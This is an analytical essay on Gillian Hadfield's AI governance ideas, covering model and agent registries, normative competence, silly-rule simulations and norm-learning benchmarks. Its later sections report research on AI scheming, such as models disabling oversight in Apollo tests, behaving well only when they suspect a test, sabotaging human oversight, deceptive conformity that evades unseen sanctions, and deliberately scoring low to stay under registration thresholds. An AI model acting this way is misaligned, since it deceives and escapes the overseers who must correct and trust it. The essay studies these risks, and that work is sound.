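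McKernon and colleagues would keep the registry inside government, and they cite credit ratings and Boeing's safety certification as warnings against outsourcing. Their proposal is compatible with Hadfield's plan for private regulators, despite the apparent tension, because officials who run a registry would gain some of the expertise they need to supervise those regulators.

### Hard cases

GPT-4 was soon no longer at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch's list of very large models included 14 with higher estimates, including one still in training, and eight more whose training compute it could not estimate. Many models may soon exceed even the study's higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of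 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Hadfield replies that she always expected the threshold to move, because it marks the limit of what the government knows about models rather than the point at which they become dangerous.

Raising the computing threshold exempts more small but capable models. On Epoch AI's capability index, the original GPT-4 scores about 126. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scores about 148 but took little more than a quarter as much computing to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores about 150 in a later Epoch AI table and took less than half of GPT-4's computing. Both models would have to be registered under a threshold based on capability but not under one based on computing. The 2023 proposal used both measures but did not explain what to do when they conflict. Hadfield says a registry would help governments discover whether small models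 need regulation, but it can't do so directly if those models aren't registered.

Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are also open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In her 2026 paper, Hadfield wrote that open-weight models did not yet count as frontier models because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. This was already wrong by training computation, since Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B had used nearly twice as much as GPT-4. A single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 can now run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Epoch AI, though the lag may be longer outside benchmarks. An official could stop cloud companies from selling access to a suspended model but couldn't delete the copies on people's computers. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads for its own use.

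Models that a company keeps in-house would not have to be registered, because the duty to register begins with deployment. McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model could cause harm if it leaked or escaped control during testing. They chose the later date to reduce the burden on developers and to get more accurate information. By contrast, pesticide makers must register before manufacturing begins, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design phase. If the most worrying AI models are the ones companies hold back, a registry that starts at deployment will omit the models officials most need to know about.

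### Could officials run it?

Guha and colleagues doubt that registration is as simple as it looks. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and they can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Yet in one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. An AI registry would also contain some claims about models that only an in-depth audit could check. The buyer's duty helps little here, because a buyer can confirm that an entry exists but not that it is true. Hadfield proposes penalising fraud and hiring expert staff, but this depends on the public capacity that Guha and colleagues think may be missing.

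A registry could also receive more models than it can handle. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 120,000 when Guha and colleagues wrote, and registering even a small share of them could overwhelm an office. A high threshold solves this but misses capable small models. Developers can also design around a threshold, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it made slower chips that fell just below American export limits. A developer might train a model to score too low on a test to require registration. A model that is genuinely below the threshold can also cross it later, when somebody gives it new tools or further training.

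Registration could also reduce public knowledge if it burdened the open-source researchers who produce much of that knowledge. Hadfield replies that the scheme requires information a careful developer should already have. She cites the article by Guha and colleagues and agrees that governments must weigh the burden against the benefits.

The article does find benefits, such as less misreporting by hedge funds after registration became mandatory. But Guha and colleagues think registration is most useful when it informs a particular government decision. Hadfield wants the registry partly because governments don't yet know which decisions they will face. Her approach is reasonable for a handful of leading developers, since registering them is a small burden and governments still know little about what they will need to regulate. It is harder to defend for thousands of smaller models. Cuéllar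 co-wrote both the proposal and this critique, so the objections seem more like conditions for a workable registry than a rejection of the idea.

### Comparison with actual rules

Several governments have adopted parts of the scheme:

| Rule | Registration | Confidential disclosure | Buyer's duty | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal | Frontier models | Yes | Yes | Only as a penalty for bad disclosures; Hadfield's 2026 version adds suspension over risks |
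| US executive order of 2023 | Reports to government, but no registry | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems; developers also notify regulators of the largest models | Yes, alongside public entries | Only for public bodies using high-risk systems | Yes, regulators can require withdrawal |
| China's AI filings | Influential algorithms and generative AI | Yes, including a self-assessment | For public services built on another company's model | Yes |
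| California's SB 53 | No | Incidents and risks from internal use | No | No, fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers file with a state office, but there is no model registry | Incident reports | No | No, fines |

The American order's reporting requirements came closest to the confidential reports on frontier models in the proposal. They applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and covered planned training as well as finished models, so officials would have learned about models earlier than through the registry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order appeared three months after the proposal, but Hadfield and her co-authors do not claim to have influenced it, and the similarity alone does not establish a link.

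Hadfield and colleagues' proposal is even less likely to have influenced the registries in China and the EU. McKernon and colleagues date China's algorithm registry to 2021, two years before the proposal. Its main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion. It is also closer to licensing than Hadfield's scheme is. A draft Chinese standard from 2024 would require a generative model to answer a set share of test questions correctly. The EU's draft law already included a public database when Hadfield and colleagues wrote their proposal, and they presented their confidential registry as an alternative to it.

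Cuéllar, one of the registry proposal's three authors, co-led the expert report on frontier AI policy that California Governor Newsom commissioned. The report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but a model registry was not among its main proposals. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, drew on the report but did not include a registry.

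Federal policy has since moved further away. An executive order of June 2026 lets frontier developers voluntarily share models with government evaluators, but explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield has extended the idea to AI agents, systems that turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out with tools such as email or payment accounts. Her example comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. To succeed, an agent might commission market research, sign supply contracts, set prices and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

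Company law already solves this problem for companies by requiring each one to name someone who will accept legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down its shareholders. An agent registry could work the same way. If legislators made the user or the developer liable for everything an agent does, each agent would need a public identity tied to that person or company. Anyone dealing with the agent would have to check its registration, and officials could end its ability to trade by revoking that registration.

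Legal personhood is a more contested possibility. It would let an agent own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Hadfield thinks the law may move in this direction, as it did with companies, because tracing every transaction back to an individual is costly and it may seem unfair to hold a user responsible for something no one could have foreseen. But the people who profit from an agent could use its legal status to avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Hadfield would require agents to hold assets or insurance against claims, which reduces this risk only if the sums are large enough. Agents are also harder to identify than companies because they can quickly make many working copies of themselves.

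A legislature could require AI agents to be registered without granting them legal personhood, and could keep humans liable for everything. Private identification schemes for agents are under development, but they can bind only their members, so Hadfield thinks a public registry would still be necessary. In its 2026 consultation, Canada asked about tracking agents but did not propose it.

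## Norms and institutions compared with technical safety work

Registries and regulatory markets would govern the companies that build and sell AI. Hadfield's third idea, normative infrastructure, is about how an AI system can find out for itself what it may do. This makes it a theory of *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as the people and societies they affect would want. The theory begins with the economics of contracts.

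### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

Developers often train an AI system with a *reward function*, a formula that scores each action in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, and describing even the foreseeable ones costs too much. Some terms would also be unenforceable, because no court could check whether the worker had met them. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect reward functions to leave out things people care about, however good the engineering.

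Suppose a firm pays a mover for each box she carries across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If there is a vase in her path, she walks around it, because she might have to pay for the damage or lose future work, and she would be ashamed of breaking it. Courts and custom add an unwritten term to her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over because nothing adds such a term to its reward.

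An engineer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the penalty would be a mistake if the boxes held urgent equipment for trauma patients. It would make sense if those patients held the vase sacred and believed that breaking it would slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone can build all such judgements into a machine beforehand. They want AI systems, like the mover, to predict whether the surrounding community would punish an action and to count that against taking it. They wrote the paper at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley, a year before SRI opened, and Hadfield brought the idea with her as its first director.

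### Competence, compliance and institutions

Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell developed the theory in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their account, normative infrastructure must classify actions as acceptable or not, through a court, a legislature or shared custom, and it must get people to punish the same violations. Punishment can be as mild as criticism or a refusal to do business. Once a group punishes violations reliably, its members have a selfish reason to comply.

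*Normative competence* is an agent's ability to find out and follow the norms in force. A competent agent notices a sanction, works out which action caused it and behaves differently next time. In the paper's mathematical definition, an agent starts with beliefs about what a community forbids and how its members respond, and updates them with experience. It is competent to within ε if its average payoff across many possible communities is no more than ε below that of an agent that knew each community's norms from the start. ε can't reach zero if the only way to learn a rule is to break it.

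Most alignment methods train values into a model before release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers. In Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Hadfield and her co-authors consider these methods worthwhile but insufficient, because norms differ between communities and change after training ends.

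Work on norms and institutions overlaps with technical safety work. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its models distinguishes predictable rules from judgement that can adapt to new situations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an approach favouring judgement should, in principle, cope better with changing circumstances. Hadfield and her co-authors propose *Model Specification Institutions*, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for AI agents. These bodies would also supply training examples and answer agents' questions through a live service.

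A local official might urge an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. If a retail trade association had set up an institution with a norm against yielding to political pressure, the agent could ask whether the norm covers this case. Anthropic could also train a model to refuse. The disagreement is mainly over who decides, because Hadfield and her co-authors object to developers choosing the people who set the standard.

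### Groups with pointless rules

An agent that reads norms has to handle rules that serve no visible purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these *silly rules*. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men make far more arrows than they need and keep them warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Other villagers mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, so a robot that learned to make arrows but skipped the useless steps would break the group's norms.

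Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that silly rules help people judge whether a group still enforces its important ones. They tested this by simulating 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of an outsider and another is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. If a share *θ* of the group are punishers, the victim's average payoff is *θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing, but both agents still learn about each other. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they will punish.

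One test made the agents less certain how many of the others were punishers. The true share stayed at 60 percent, but the agents' confidence in that figure fell from the equivalent of 50 past observations to the equivalent of two. Meeting one non-punisher would now cut an agent's estimate from 60 to 40 percent, instead of to 59. In groups where nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and signalling put little burden on agents, they could correct their estimates at little risk. About 75 percent of those groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Even the surviving groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

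When the share of punishers actually fell to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a success, because members could now expect to lose points by staying. But when each signal took 0.02 points from a punisher, the stable groups with the most silly rules also collapsed. With nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher loses 0.02 points ten times, or 0.2 in all, which cancels the victim's average gain of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

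Those agents knew the rules from the start. Four years later, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn to enforce and obey them, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. DeepMind researchers ran the experiments, and Hadfield, a co-author, listed SRI among her affiliations. Eight neural networks at a time searched a simulated field for berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, any later berries it ate were worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to discover the cause.

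The experiment had three versions. The first had no rules. The second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that the others could see. When an agent punished a marked agent, the marked agent lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. An agent that punished an unmarked one lost 20 points. The third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

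Agents did better with the useful taboo than with none, and better still when the pointless taboo was added. According to Köster and colleagues, an agent that has learned to chase and punish one kind of rule-breaker can punish any kind, but it must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The pointless taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, so the group learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berries. This benefit outweighed the 20 points the group lost overall with each punishment. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues found the improvement in the middle stages of learning, so it may not last once a group has learned its rules. The experimenters supplied the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the study does not show how either would arise.

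### Tests on language models

Language models' training data already contains many human norms, so a fair test needs norms that aren't in that data. *Normative Modules* (2024), a forerunner of the latest tests, found that agents with a component for reading norms were quicker than agents without one to identify which of several institutions their group obeyed. Two studies from late 2026 go further, but they are the work of Hadfield's group at Johns Hopkins, not SRI.

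In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model as a newcomer in a group debating hard exam questions. The group enforced one of 48 invented norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". When the newcomer broke the norm, members answered "No response", so it lost access to their reasoning. A memory of the last ten debates helped little, and the newcomer's accuracy stalled below 30 percent until the researchers added a component that looked for norms and edited its messages.

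The newcomer then copied too much, imitating individual members' unenforced quirks along with the real norm. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component concluded that every message also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Wynn and colleagues next limited answers to 200 words and gave members quirks that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer useless actions when copying takes more effort. The models mostly didn't cut back in this way, and with the best-performing one, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

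Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested stronger models in simulated places such as a café or a clothing store. A newcomer ran errands among five to nine other agents for 200 steps, under one of 50 hidden norms about matters such as which door to use or how to queue. A red X marked anyone who broke the norm. The researchers then measured how often the newcomer could finish a new errand without a violation:

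| Newcomer | Errands finished with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human for each norm | 88.0% |

The models could obey a norm but often failed to work out what it was. They learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised the inference only after it received a red X itself. Training on some norms raised a small model's score on unfamiliar ones from 0 to only 13.7 percent. The human figure overstates typical performance because it takes the best result for each of 25 norms, and on average only four people tried each one.

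The two studies had different results on imitation. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents a harmless habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had mastered. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. A red X is a much clearer signal than silence, and the debate newcomer was a far smaller model, so indiscriminate copying is probably not a fixed trait of language models.

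The foraging and punishment simulations show that a mechanism can work under stated assumptions, but they include nothing like a frontier model. The two later studies test language models, but with norms that stay fixed. *NormGym* also has immediate, public sanctions for every violation, which few workplaces have. It therefore doesn't test whether an agent still follows a norm when it expects to get away with breaking it, which is the question that matters most for safety.

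### Three technical organisations

METR, a research non-profit in California, measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Apollo Research, in London, looks for *scheming*, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people overseeing it. In Apollo's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), five of six models schemed in at least one test, for example by trying to disable oversight when it conflicted with the goal they had received. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could block an AI agent's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

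| | Normative approach | METR | Apollo Research | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Agents can't tell what a community permits, and institutions can't yet tell them | Dangerous abilities may arrive before safeguards | Models may deceive their overseers | Goal-seeking AI may escape human control |
| Evidence | Contract theory, simulations and tests with invented norms | Tasks timed against skilled people | Scenarios that give models a reason to deceive | Theoretical argument and technical research |
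| Output | Definitions, benchmarks and designs for institutions | Capability measurements and risk assessments | Tests for scheming and research on monitoring | A design for AI without goals of its own |
| Users | Mainly researchers | Developers, governments and forecasters | Developers and governments | Developers who need a guardrail |
| What would count against it | Ordinary training copes with unfamiliar norms, or competent agents cheat when unobserved | Scores fail to predict performance in real work | Scheming in tests has no counterpart in real use | The system develops goals, or can't predict harm well enough |

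METR and Apollo have an advantage because developers can use their results on a particular model before release. A high score on *NormGym* indicates that a model learns local rules well, which is useful for a care robot or a purchasing agent but does not rule out sabotage. The proposed institutions are even further from use, since they cannot be fully tested until somebody builds one and agents consult it.

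### Can institutions bind a deceptive system?

The main technical objection is that sanctions work only on behaviour that somebody detects. An AI system that deceives its overseers could obey every rule it expects them to enforce and break the rest. Normative competence might even help it do so, because an agent that is good at predicting punishment can also predict when it won't be punished. Wynn and colleagues warn that their research could make "deceptive conformity" easier. Hadfield accepts that people can't currently interpret the software of advanced models, so looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem either.

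Hadfield and her co-authors address part of this problem by separating competence from *normative compliance*, which means following a community's rules even when a violation would go unpunished. They measure it by counting how many more forbidden actions, noticed or not, an agent takes than it would under the community's stable pattern of behaviour. This identifies the right goal, but an overseer can count only the violations they can see.

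In their 2018 paper on contracts, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered AI that strategically resists correction and made suggestions they called speculative. One was to treat a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, since a badly aligned system has more to lose when people overrule it. They acknowledged that such a system could get around this test by asking only about harmless choices.

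Apollo's work with OpenAI provides a more direct test. The Knight paper suggests that agents could consult a community's standards through *deliberative alignment*, a method that trains a model to reason about a written specification before it acts. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI used this method to teach models a specification against scheming, and covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. A written norm can clearly change a model's behaviour, but an agent is competent rather than compliant if it behaves well because it suspects a test.

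Hadfield's side can reply that technical methods still require someone to decide what counts as aligned. METR can measure how capable a model is, but someone has to decide how much capability is too much. LawZero's guardrail needs a threshold for acceptable harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from economics that individual preferences alone can't produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so a society must make collective judgements that some of its members will reject. Someone also has to enforce those judgements against companies that would rather ignore a bad test result, and licensed regulators would do that.

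This reply shows why institutions are necessary, but not that they can control a deceptive model. The mover avoids the vase partly because she would feel ashamed. To give an AI system an equivalent of shame, its developers must train it to count predicted disapproval as a real reason against an action, even when no one is watching. That is a technical alignment problem of the kind Apollo and LawZero study. Until someone solves it, institutions can most reliably influence the people and companies that control the system.

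### Where the approaches meet

SRI's researchers work on technical safety as well as norms and institutions. David Duvenaud, who took over Hadfield's chair, and Roger Grosse co-wrote *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), an Anthropic study of whether models could secretly undermine human decisions and oversight. The study is much closer to Apollo's work than to contract theory.

Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which combines the two approaches. It describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system staging a takeover. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. People's collective influence could decline even if each AI system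 did what its owner asked.

The Knight paper similarly argues that people follow the law partly because others refuse to deal with those who break it, and that this pressure weakens if AI agents replace human business partners and deal with anyone. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want agents to take part in enforcement, for example by avoiding suppliers that ignore court orders. They would also let an institution answer some questions using predictions of what a human jury would decide, checked regularly against real cases. *Gradual Disempowerment* also raises a difficulty for this plan. If AI makes most of the predictions and real cases become rare, people could gradually lose control of the institution meant to keep AI under their control.

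### From research to practice

The documented uses of these ideas are in other research. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the 2018 paper on incomplete contracts. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists "normatively competent agents" among its main applications and warns that AI agents could break the norms and institutions people maintain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes rules that would let people send AI agents to websites on their behalf if the agents disclose whom they represent and why. It describes the infrastructure for such agents as "conspicuously lacking", and the same could also be said of the infrastructure that Hadfield's programme calls for.

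Anthropic's preference for judgement over rigid rules is the nearest parallel in laboratory practice, but it is only a resemblance, and the company still writes the document itself. The Knight paper presents website certificates and shared databases of illegal images, which already do some of what it proposes for AI agents, as models to adapt. A regulator that wanted to require normative competence would first need an accepted way to measure it. Wynn and colleagues describe their October 2026 study as the first to test this ability in language models.
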